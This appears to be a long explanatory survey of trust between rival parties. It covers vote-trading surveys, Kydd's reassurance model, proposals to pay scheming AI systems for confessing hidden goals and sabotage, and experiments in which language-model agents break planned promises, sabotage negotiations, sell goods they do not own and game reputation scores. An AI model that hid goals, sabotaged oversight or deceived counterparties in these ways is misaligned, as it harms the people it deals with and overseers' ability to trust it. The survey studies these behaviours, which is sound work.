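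Pelc also asked for people's main reason to think twice.

| Main reason to hesitate | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

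Doubt about Taylor was the most common worry on both issues. On abortion, though, the two moral objections together were more common (29 per cent). Holding Taylor's donation in escrow would not change the minds of people with moral objections, because they object to the deal itself.

The second experiment included only Democrats and Republicans and used public parks as the alternative cause. Pelc ran it in the last days before the presidential election, and even then 83 per cent agreed. Strong partisans were less willing than moderate ones (78 per cent against 88).

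Pelc's model predicts that people will prefer to deal with a more committed opponent, since stopping that person's donation achieves more. But describing the other person as strongly committed rather than moderate made no difference in the survey. Pelc suggests that dislike of strong opponents cancelled out the greater benefit of dealing with them. Respondents may also have paid little attention to the description.

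Telling people that members of Congress trade votes made those people less willing to make trades of their own, although Pelc had expected it to make such deals seem normal. The effect was strongest among people who judge actions by duty rather than by results. In the second experiment, respondents did not become significantly friendlier towards the other party when Pelc told them that the other side had accepted the deal.

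These surveys probably overstate how many people would go through with a deal. No money changed hands, so respondents gave up nothing by agreeing and could not be betrayed. Pelc also told them what Taylor intended to do with the money, so they had no reason to worry about counterfactual trust.

Before the 2000 American presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones, and each agreed to vote for the other's candidate. Ord reports that such sites let thousands of people post offers. Because ballots are secret, nobody could check whether a partner had kept the deal. But in Ord's example both voters wanted to keep George W. Bush out of office, which must have made cheating less tempting.

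### Trust games between supporters of rival parties

In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood had Americans play a trust game for money after seeing a short profile of the other player that included their party. People sent supporters of their own party about 10 per cent more than the average amount. In a game where the recipient could not send any money back, people gave supporters of their own party 24 per cent more than the average.

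The bias was therefore larger when the decision didn't involve trust. This suggests that partisans favour their own side mainly because they want it to have the money, and less because they expect opponents to cheat. Anyone trying to arrange a deal could use better evidence of an opponent's honesty to correct low expectations of it, but that evidence would do little to sway someone who doesn't want the opponent to gain.

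Westwood, Iyengar and colleagues later found similar favouritism in Britain, Belgium and Spain. In these countries and the United States, partisans discriminated more against the other party's supporters than against people of another religion, language or region. But the gap in the American trust game was modest, and people still sent money to supporters of the other party, so knowing that a stranger votes for an opposing party seems to reduce trust without eliminating it.

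### A first step that only a friendly state would take

Two rival states have a harder problem than two donors, because neither knows whether the other wants a deal to succeed. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd models states as either security seekers, which prefer to return cooperation, or expansionists, which prefer to exploit it. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. For Kydd, trust is a state's belief that the other prefers to return cooperation.

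A state can show that it seeks security rather than expansion by first making a concession large enough that an expansionist would refuse to make it, but small enough that a security seeker would risk it. Saying that it wants peace is not enough, because an expansionist would say the same.

In a simplified example, a state considers withdrawing some armoured divisions from a border before negotiating a larger agreement. Each division is worth 1 unit to a security seeker, which needs it only for defence, and 3 to an expansionist, which could also use it to seize land. If the other side responds by signing the agreement, a security seeker gains 12 and an expansionist, which would cheat, gains 18. Both think there is an even chance of that response, so a security seeker's expected gain is 6 and an expansionist's is 9.

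| Divisions withdrawn | Cost to a security seeker (expected gain 6) | Cost to an expansionist (expected gain 9) | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | both |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | only a security seeker |
| 7 | 7 | 21 | neither |

If the state withdraws two divisions, its rival learns nothing, because a trustworthy state and an untrustworthy one would both do that. If it withdraws four, the rival can conclude that the state is a security seeker. Withdrawing four is still a gamble, because there is an even chance that the rival will offer nothing in return. Kydd's central result is that reassurance works when trustworthy states will accept more risk for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

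Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute about whether such steps can overcome deep distrust. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other, so that even two peaceful states will end up competing. Others hold that a peaceful state can always find a suitable signal. The example shows how the optimists could be right. Even if the chance of a response falls from 50 per cent to 10, a security seeker will risk up to 1.2 divisions and an expansionist up to 0.6, so only the security seeker would withdraw a whole division. But if an expansionist stood to gain 36 or more by cheating, rather than 18, it would copy any withdrawal that a security seeker was willing to make, and no first step would reveal which kind of state had taken it.

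Kydd reads the end of the Cold War as a case of successful reassurance. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 that required it to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States. It pulled its army out of Afghanistan, announced in December 1988 that it would cut its forces by 500,000 soldiers, and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989. An expansionist state would have been very unlikely to give up so much, and Western leaders gradually came to believe that Soviet aims had changed. A pause in nuclear testing in 1985, which conceded less, had convinced few of them.

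Other scholars, including Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, emphasise Soviet economic decline. If the Soviet Union could no longer afford its army, even an expansionist government might have cut it, so the cuts would be weaker evidence of Soviet intentions. This explanation fits the troop reductions better than it fits the decision to let allied governments fall, which meant losing a buffer the Soviet Union had kept by force for forty years.

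### Deals between developers and AI systems

Some AI safety researchers have proposed making deals with AI systems. Training may give a system goals that its developer did not intend, and the system may hide them. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers systems that are too weak to seize control but could quietly sabotage safety research. Such a system can expect a more capable one to replace it soon, probably with different goals again, so it might settle for a modest payment. Redwood Research suggests giving money to a foundation whose trustees would represent the system's interests. In return, the system would reveal its hidden goals, stop any sabotage and report security flaws. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept the agreement.

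The system would have good reason to doubt the offer. Its developer chooses what it learns in training and often tests it in invented situations. Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, points out that the developer could have fabricated both the signed contract and the foundation's website. AI systems also cannot own property or enforce contracts, as *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* observes, so people might take back even a real payment once they had the confession. The developer could offer more to make up for these doubts. A system that saw only a one-in-five chance of being paid would need five times what it would accept if payment were certain, but Redwood Research warns that an implausibly high offer is harder to believe.

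Developers also have doubts, because they could not immediately check a promise never to seize power, and a system that makes a promise in one conversation may not act on it in another. The *taxonomy* therefore favours deals in which developers get something they can verify at once, such as evidence of past misconduct, and give compensation they cannot later reverse.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes that developers reserve a pair of markers for statements they guarantee to be true. They would filter the markers out of everyone else's messages, log each use and publish a report every quarter. They would also save the systems they deploy, so that they could later compensate any systems their deception had harmed. The policy would mostly rule out false offers of cooperation, which is a drawback because developers learn a lot about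 AI systems by deceiving them in tests.

This proposal is for a fictional company, and actual promises are more limited. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to preserving its deployed models except in extreme cases, such as a legal order to delete them. It has also committed to interviewing models about their preferences when it retires them. It hopes for "trusted communication in both directions" but says it cannot promise Claude a future in which AI systems receive appropriate care and respect.

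*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, in Transformer, describes an experiment that involved a real payment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked instead of lying to them, and sometimes also offered to donate to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and they donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish. The experiment therefore shows that Claude would respond to an offer, but doesn't establish that it wanted the money.

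One objection, from a commenter on the *taxonomy*, is that technology companies have no political or moral authority to negotiate for their governments, let alone for humanity. Peter Salib, a law professor, told Transformer that confessing may be a bad bargain for a system, because its developer may then modify it or keep it out of use. Transformer also points out that if a developer pays for evidence of past scheming, a system might scheme in order to have something to sell. Redwood Research would pay only systems that really had been scheming, but that does not remove the incentive.

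Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests preparing for deals with AI systems during training, by teaching them to prefer modest certain gains to larger uncertain ones. Such a system would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have the wrong goals, it might also choose a reliable payment over a rebellion that had little chance of success. The developer would still have to convince the system that it would be paid, because accepting an unreliable offer would also be a gamble.

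### What conflicting values add

Much of the difficulty in these cases would remain even without moral disagreement. Suppose two neighbours want the same strip of land, and each is about to spend $1,000 on a lawyer. The two lawyers would offset each other, so the neighbours agree not to hire them. Either could gain by secretly hiring one, and either might have only pretended to be planning to hire one, to win a concession. The neighbours therefore need both factual and counterfactual trust, as Rebecca and Christopher do. Kydd's expansionists likewise want more of the territory and power that every state wants.

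But one neighbour could buy the other out, whereas Rebecca and Christopher need a third cause that they both value. Pelc argues that such causes become scarcer as political parties divide over more issues.

Conflicting values can also give people a principled excuse for cheating, like the charity that might break its promise to save lives. A neighbour tempted to secretly hire a lawyer has no such excuse, and may feel too guilty to do it. But the excuse only works for people who think a good cause justifies breaking a promise, so what two people think about promises is a better guide to whether they can trust each other than how much they disagree about guns.

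Signals also become harder to read. Withdrawing four divisions is reassuring only because everyone knows roughly what a division is worth to a state that plans to attack. Nobody knows in the same way what an AI system with unfamiliar goals values. It might give up money, computing time or even its own continued operation without losing anything it cares about, so its developer could not tell whether a first step was a real sacrifice.

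## How AI agents trust and betray one another in experiments

Companies already send AI agents to deal with people whose goals may differ from those of the agent's principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) mentions one product that disputes bills by telephone and another that calls small businesses to ask about prices. When two such agents meet, each has to decide how far to trust the other. Most of the evidence on how they do this comes from games between language models, which today's agents run on. In these games, researchers can erase a player's memory or read its private plan before it makes a promise, which they can't do with people.

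### Paying to check a teammate

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much agents paid to check each other's work. Four agents have to escape from a room by giving a four-part password. Each agent solves one arithmetic puzzle to get one part. It can see which agents have endorsed an answer to each of the other three puzzles, but not the answers themselves. In every round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to solve another agent's puzzle itself, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins.

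Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth is a script, and Chen decides whether its answers are right. The other agents can only infer that the script is wrong, for example when two agents endorse different answers to its puzzle or a volunteer dies.

An agent may check its teammates' answers often because it distrusts them or because it is cautious with everyone. To separate the two, Chen counted how many checks a model made per game when it remembered nothing from earlier games, and again when it carried a summary from one game to the next and its scripted teammate always answered correctly. Chen used any drop in checks as the measure of the trust the model had formed. Chen ran at least 50 separate games with each memoryless model, five series with a reliable script, and ten series of 11 games for each pattern of failures.

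| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable teammate | Change | Coins kept per agent, reliable teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 3.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 3.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 0.86 |

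The four more capable models learned to check much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether the drop in checking by GPT-5.4-mini is statistically significant.

Flash finished last in every version of the game. It kept checking instead of volunteering, and when the script sometimes failed, 99 per cent of Flash's deaths came in rounds when nobody had offered a password. Its lack of trust only partly explains its poor results. GPT-5.4-mini also learned to trust only a little, but it kept more coins than either Claude model because it had never checked much. In the table, models that checked more kept fewer coins, without exception. This is almost inevitable in a game where checks cost money and delay leads to deaths, so the result doesn't establish that trusting agents do better elsewhere.

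The measure also covers checks on the whole team. Only about 7 per cent of the checks GPT-5.1 made without memory were on the script, so nearly all of the fall came from checking other copies of itself less. All four agents want to escape, so none gains by giving a wrong answer. The game therefore tests only whether agents learn to trust each other's competence.

### After a teammate fails

Trust is only useful if the trustor withdraws it when it is misplaced, and most of the models did so to some extent. When the script was right for three games and then wrong twice, Opus made 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when the script never failed, and Sonnet made 2.87, compared with 2.20.

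A single failure in the first game had more varied effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as much as it did without memory, even though ten correct answers followed. GPT-5.1 and Opus came to partly trust the script's team, and Sonnet checked no more than if the failure had never happened.

The models also differed in which teammates they checked after that early failure. GPT-5.1 increased the share of its checks directed at the script from 7 to 48 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3 to 28 per cent. The two Claude models divided their checks among their teammates much as before, so they spent coins checking agents that had made no mistake.

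Chen then compared two failures in a row, in games 1 and 2, with two failures spread apart, in games 1 and 5. Sonnet directed 57 per cent of its checks at the script after adjacent failures and 24 per cent after separated ones. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. An agent that only counted failures would have been at least as suspicious in the second case, because the latest failure was more recent. Chen suggests that agents remember their partners as a short story, and that two failures together make a clearer story than two separate ones. The total number of checks barely differed between the two patterns, though, so the spacing of failures affected what the agents checked rather than how often they checked. Chen tabulates this comparison only for the two Claude models. If other models behave the same way, a partner that planned to cheat twice would draw less suspicion by spacing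 out the breaches.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) found that agents cooperated less when they could recall more of their past play. In one three-player game, an agent that remembered only two rounds kept trying to cooperate with two partners that remembered 80. Memory lets an agent learn that a partner is reliable, but remembering old defections also gives it reasons to defect again.

### Promises that agents plan to break

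In other experiments, agents can gain by deceiving each other. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced to the others what it would do, and then acted. They counted a promise as broken if the agent's action differed from its announcement, and the breach as planned if its private plan did too. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 126 combinations of game, group and speaking order, with 20 trials of each.

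The Diner's Dilemma, a prisoner's dilemma with five players, gives the clearest results. Five diners agree to split the bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the diner, while an expensive one costs $8 and is worth $10. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each comes out $3 ahead. If one diner switches to the expensive one, everyone's share of the bill rises to $3.20, which leaves that diner $6.80 ahead and the others $1.80 ahead. If they all switch, each comes out $2 ahead.

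In this game, GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7 per cent of their promises by announcing the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. They had planned almost every breach, but they gained nothing from lying. Because all five did this, each got $2 a round, the same as if they had all ordered the expensive dish openly.

How often each model lied depended on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 62 per cent of its promises in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to give up a dollar to save everyone from losing five. It broke none in the Weakest Link, where the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. In that game, all five Claude agents made the maximum effort and earned the maximum of $5 each, while GPT-5.2 agents broke 15 per cent of their promises and averaged 62 cents.

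Shi and colleagues tested 18 groups of agents, one for each combination of model and game, with every agent in a group running on the same model. Agents broke promises in 17 of the groups, and in 13 of those they had planned most of the breaches. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned fewer than 5 per cent of its breaches and probably changed its plans after the other agents said what they would do.

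These rates may overstate how often agents lie elsewhere. Shi and colleagues told the agents to maximise their own outcome and asked them separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. A model's written plan may also be an inaccurate account of what produces its choice. Shi and colleagues warn against using their figures as estimates for agents in commercial use.

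### Honest agents that do not cooperate

A broken promise can leave the other side better off. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98.4 per cent of their promises, but they did it by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They averaged $2.99 each, almost the full reward for cooperation. Even so, they rated each other's trustworthiness at an average of 1.07 on a scale from 1 to 5.

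The reverse happened when Claude and GPT agents played the dining game together. At first, both promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4, although their orders had not changed. The ratings measured whether an agent did what it had announced, not whether it cooperated. The second agent in the two-organisation example would earn a high rating if it announced that it would keep all 30 units and then kept them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of nine models in one-off games, therefore classifies broken promises by who benefits from them.

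In some mixed groups, deception was profitable. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 2 cents a round in the Diner's Dilemma, while the Claude agents earned $2.62 each. Among four GPT agents, it earned 82 cents to their $2.37. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues think that Llama took the others' announcements as commitments and ordered cheaply in response, while the other models treated announcements as nonbinding. Consistent with this, Llama did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing more announcements.

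Their explanation doesn't fit all their data. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llamas earned $4.38 each and the GPT agents only $1.53. A fixed tendency to believe announcements cannot produce both results. Shi and colleagues sensibly conclude that anyone combining models from different developers should test that combination first.

### Gossip among selfish agents

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gossip could keep agents cooperating with partners they will never meet again. Its donation game works like Nowak and Sigmund's model of indirect reciprocity, except that the recipient sends everyone a message, in one of five tones, about what the donor did. The agents are instructed to maximise their own long-run returns.

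Without gossip, agents running on six of the eight models never helped anyone, and agents on the most helpful model helped 36 per cent of the time. With gossip, agents helped in 60 to 100 per cent of rounds, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues ran each model only five times, and some results varied greatly from run to run.

Gossip worked best under the conditions that the theory of indirect reciprocity predicts. Agents helped more when they placed more weight on future rounds. When the number of rounds was known in advance, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some of the simpler chat models kept helping. The reasoning models thus behaved much more like game theory's selfish trustee than people do in trust games.

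The system also coped with some bad actors. One agent always refused to help and stayed silent, and the others helped it less as news of its conduct spread. In another test, two agents never helped anyone, praised each other and invented complaints about the rest. With most models, these two earned less than the honest agents, who compared the gossip with their own experience. Cooperation fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 and did not tell agents which digit meant approval. Even when agents were told, several models did worse than with full messages.

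Gossip also raised the agents' joint earnings in an investment game and a simulated market. But Zhu and colleagues tested it under favorable conditions. Every action had a witness who could report it to everyone, no agent could start again under a new name, and nobody could delete messages as the dishonest host did in the simulated town. Each agent also had only four chances to donate, although the instructions described an endless game.

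*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) had models play a repeated trust game with the same partner, with an expected length of between 3 and 20 rounds. Models did better when games were long enough for cooperation to settle than when they were very short, but beyond that, more rounds helped only some models. Some models rarely betrayed a partner that had just cooperated, while others did so much more often.

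### What agents say about whom they trust

Asking an agent how much it trusts another would be far easier than running these games. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of measuring trust to see whether they give similar results. The first was a psychological questionnaire with 18 questions, such as whether the partner is thoroughly dependable. The second was a set of investment games with budgets of up to $100,000. The third was whether the agent changed an answer it would normally give when the partner argued against it.

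Before these tests, some agents chatted with their partner for three turns, some read a friendly conversation written in advance, and some had instructions describing a long collaboration. These methods were meant to build trust, and all of them made agents easier to persuade, even though the partner's arguments were word for word the same. Friendly chat also raised some questionnaire scores.

The correlations between the three measures ranged from weak to strongly negative, so a method that raised one kind of trust often did nothing for another or reduced it. Friendly chat combined with trusting instructions worked best for persuasion and worst for investment. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire mostly records flattery, since models tend to tell people what they want to hear. The persuasion test is a poor measure of good judgement, because small talk is no evidence that somebody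 is right about politics. Every agent was also talking to a copy of itself, and the models tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) are now old.

Models are not very good at predicting their own conduct in trust games. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models how traits such as age or education would affect the amount a person sends, and then had the models play 50 invented people. For Llama 3.1 70B, the typical correlation between the predicted and actual order was about 0.5, and in one version of the test the model got the effect of age exactly backwards. Most of the models' forecasts of a single character's moves also became less accurate for later moves. The study tested how models imitate people, so it doesn't measure how much a model trusts another AI system, but it suggests that an organisation should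 not rely on an agent's own account of what it will do.

How much an agent risks may have little to do with how much it predicts it will get back. *Social Priors* (2026) describes versions of the OLMo model trained on prosocial or antisocial material. The antisocial version predicted that a stranger would return $13.20 if it sent its whole $10, but it sent only $1.10. By Coleman's rule, an agent maximizing its expected earnings should have sent all $10. The prosocial version predicted a slightly smaller return, $12.60, but sent three times as much as the antisocial version.

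Researchers have had more success when they infer a model's expectations from what it does. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimated these expectations from a long series of a model's responses in trust games, and the estimates predicted how much the model would return when it played the trustee.

### Negotiating with a saboteur

Agents that represent different organisations have to trust each other while they compete over terms. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied five agents negotiating over a building project on behalf of parties such as a company, a ministry and a local community. They had to settle five issues, and a deal needed four of the five votes. Each agent had its own private scores for the options and a minimum it would accept. One agent had the secret goal of making the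 talks fail. The same five agents held 20 negotiations, each about a different project, and carried over only their trust scores from one to the next. Sarker and colleagues ran ten series of 20 negotiations for each version of the experiment.

One of their methods for calculating trust, the beta reputation system, is older than language models. An agent counts the good and bad things it has seen a partner do. In the simplest form, with g good observations and b bad ones, its trust is

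(g + 1)/(g + b + 2).

A stranger starts with a trust score of one half, and a partner with six good observations and one bad one scores 7/9, or 78 per cent. The version in the experiment also gave older evidence less weight. Other agents scored their partners against either a fixed list of criteria or their own criteria.

The agents were good at finding the saboteur. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, they gave it the lowest score in at least 82 per cent of assessments. But the results for Grok agents in a second setting, with only one hard bargainer, show that finding the saboteur did not by itself help agents reach deals.

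| What the honest agents had | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Their own scores, no advice | 35.5–45% |
| Random scores, with advice on using them | 55.5% |
| Their own scores, with advice on using them | 58–68.5% |

Part of the improvement may have come from the advice itself, since agents with random scores also did somewhat better than agents with none, although the difference was not statistically significant. Sarker and colleagues also gave agents with advice the scores that agents had formed without it. The agents with advice reached deals 61.5 to 66 per cent of the time, so the scores had been good enough, but the agents that formed them had failed to use them.

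Their private reasoning suggests two causes. First, agents that trust each other can still disagree about how to divide the gains. One agent rejected a trusted partner's proposal worth 77 points to hold out for one worth 92. Second, an agent can misjudge whose votes a deal needs. One correctly identified the saboteur, but voted against a deal in the last round because it expected the saboteur to reject it. The four honest agents had enough votes to pass the deal without the saboteur, so the agent's own vote blocked it.

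Advice helped Gemini agents much less, which were often better than Grok agents at identifying the saboteur. The experiment ended at the vote, so no agent had to carry out its side of the bargain. The results are therefore about whom to believe during negotiations, not whether agents keep their agreements.

### Orders to cheat

Developers train their models on similar text and teach nearly all of them to be helpful. Two agents may therefore cooperate out of habit, without judging each other trustworthy, and might stop if ordered to. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 20 characters to play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Half of the characters were self-interested or emotionally volatile, yet both sides cooperated in about 74 per cent of rounds. Two of the models cooperated in every round of most games.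 Each model always played against a copy of itself with the same instructions, which may have encouraged cooperation, and playing a selfish character differs from being ordered to cheat.

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated three markets in which 100 agents bought and sold second-hand goods for different users. After 30 simulated days, they copied each market, put a new model in charge of 20 of the agents, and ran it for another week. In some copies, the 20 agents kept their ordinary instructions, which included selling only what they owned and describing it truthfully. In others, they also had sales targets and deadlines, or orders to take money from other traders by deceiving them.

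All five models sometimes promised the same item to two buyers, even under ordinary instructions. Giving the agents targets and deadlines, with no instruction to break the rules, raised the number of attempts to do this from 71 to 107. Some of these attempts may have been due to poor record-keeping rather than dishonesty, since the platform did not reserve an item once a buyer had agreed to take it, but the buyer who misses out is harmed either way.

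Instructions to cheat affected some models far more than others. The table shows the share of the tested sellers' agreed sales that both sides marked as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had claimed.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Orders to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
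| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |

Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 look equally reliable. A buyer who had studied only that week's record could not have predicted that one of them would cheat in more than half its sales if its user asked it to. The two are closely related models from the same developer, so a good result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next.

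The tested agents earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 with orders to cheat, and most of the increase came from selling things they had never owned. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings, assuming that a buyer who inspected an item before confirming the sale would notice any problem and refuse it. Earnings fell to $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 with orders to cheat, so almost all the profit from cheating disappeared. Real inspections would miss some faults, and buyers cannot inspect goods that come by post. When sellers had orders to cheat, 14 bad sales remained after the recalculation, all of them by post.

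## What follows for AI agents run by different parties

An organisation can choose its own agent's model and instructions, but it can seldom choose those of another party's agent. That agent's good record may be weak evidence of how it will behave under new instructions. How much the organisation can find out about the other agent, and what it can do after a breach, depends on which rules bind both parties.

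In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings on this basis. In the simplest, one organisation runs every agent, as when an insurer's agents read, check and pay a claim. Trust then rests on knowing where each agent came from, and the insurer can change any agent or switch it off. Errors can still spread from one agent to the next, but no agent works for a rival.

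In the next setting, several organisations run their own agents under a shared agreement, which they may have negotiated themselves or accepted from a marketplace operator. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators, because both regulators follow a common framework. Trust here is mediated, in that one organisation cannot look inside another's agent but can rely on the marketplace to check its members, keep records and settle disputes.

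In the last setting, agents meet on the open internet with no common rules. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty there as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems at first, and trusting only what one can verify. An organisation can limit its agent's powers so that the agent can do little harm, or it can adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation and look for partners that do the same. These precautions address real risks, since agents have already deleted their users' data and come across instructions that attackers had hidden online.

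An agent can also move from one setting to another without its principal noticing. For example, if a second agent suggests moving a marketplace negotiation to a private messaging service and the first agrees, the marketplace's records and dispute process may no longer cover the deal. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting agents to a list of approved channels.

### How software computes trust

Researchers studied trust between software agents long before language models. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) divides this research into two approaches. In one, each agent estimates how honest and reliable its partners are. In the other, the rules of the system make dishonesty unprofitable. The paper treats the approaches as complementary, because rules cannot always guarantee honesty without some loss of efficiency. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025)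 criticizes developers of today's agents for largely ignoring this research, and lists trust and reputation as absent from current systems.

One of the simplest estimates is the beta score, which the agents in the building negotiations used. Jøsang and Ismail designed it for online commerce in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). With r good dealings and s bad ones, the score is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), so a partner with seven good dealings and one bad one scores 80 per cent. This is above the two-thirds chance of repayment that the first agent needs before it commits its 10 units. A partner with 79 good dealings and 19 bad ones also scores 80 per cent, but on much more evidence. The score is the average of a beta distribution, which shows how likely each possible rate of good conduct is, given the record. The chance that the true rate is below two thirds is about 14 per cent for the partner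 with the short record and well under 1 per cent for the other. An organisation that could not withstand a run of losses should therefore look at the length of a record as well as the score.

Agents can combine their experience of a partner by adding together their counts of good dealings and of bad ones. Suppose one agent has had two good dealings with a partner and one bad one, which gives the partner a score of 60 per cent. Another agent reports eight good dealings with the same partner and no bad ones. Together they have had ten good dealings and one bad one, and the score rises to 85 per cent.

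But the other agent may be lying, so Jøsang and Ismail also give a way to discount its report. If the reporter's own record with the first agent is R good and S bad, the r good dealings it reports count as only

2Rr/[(S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R].

The same formula, with s in place of r in the numerator, discounts the bad dealings that the reporter describes. If the reporter has been right four times and wrong once, the eight good dealings it reports count as about 1.7, and the combined score is 70 per cent instead of 85. That is only just enough for the first agent to go ahead. A report from a stranger, for whom R is zero, has no effect on the score.

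All this assumes that a partner's conduct does not change much. Dignum and Dignum doubt that this is true of language models. An agent that booked a sensible flight home from one conference might book the flight home from the next for the morning of its last day because the ticket was on sale. Jøsang and Ismail allow for change by multiplying the weight of all earlier dealings by a factor such as 0.9 each time a new one arrives, so that older dealings count for less.

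Fading makes trust end much sooner. If nothing fades, a partner with 100 clean deals can cheat 50 times before its score drops below two thirds. With a factor of 0.9, a partner with a very long clean record starts at 92 per cent and falls below two thirds after cheating four times in a row. But trust also recovers quickly with fading, since two clean deals then bring the score back above two thirds. A partner that understood the formula could cheat in one deal out of four forever, averaging 18.75 units a deal instead of 15. The first agent would average 11.25, only a little more than the 10 it would have kept by never dealing.

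### How cheats get round a reputation

A bad reputation score does no harm to an agent that can drop it by taking a new name. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a seller that delivers poor goods, leaves as soon as it gets paid, and rejoins under another name. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this whitewashing and notes that where new names are easy to get, everyone has to distrust newcomers until they have "paid their dues".

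An upfront charge for each new name deters cheating better than giving newcomers worse terms. A newcomer's beta score is 50 per cent, so without a charge the first agent would want more than 20 units back instead of 15. An honest newcomer can offer that and recover the difference over later deals, but a cheat can offer it just as easily because it will keep all 30 units anyway. If newcomers instead pay a charge of F and get the usual terms, cheating gains 15 units now but costs another F in the next round, which is worth δF today. Cheating is then not worthwhile if δF is at least 15. With δ at 0.9, the charge would have to be about 17 units. Honest organisations would pay it only once, though small ones might be unable to afford it.

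When new names are easy to create, one party can also pose as many. This is called a Sybil attack, and the party uses its false identities to praise itself or invent complaints about its competitors. Such attacks have already happened on a large scale on *ERC-8004*, Ethereum's standard for registering AI agents and publishing reviews of them on a blockchain. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the standard's first months on three blockchains, up to 13 May 2026.

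| Blockchain | Registered agents | Agents with a valid file and a live service | Reviewers flagged as Sybils | Rated agents with no valid reviews once those are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. The median cost of faking or wrecking a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Xiong and colleagues identified Sybils from signs of coordination, so they may have flagged some honest reviewers, but even a large error would leave most of these ratings worthless. Reviewers also used incompatible scales, and few tied their reviews to a transaction that anyone could check.

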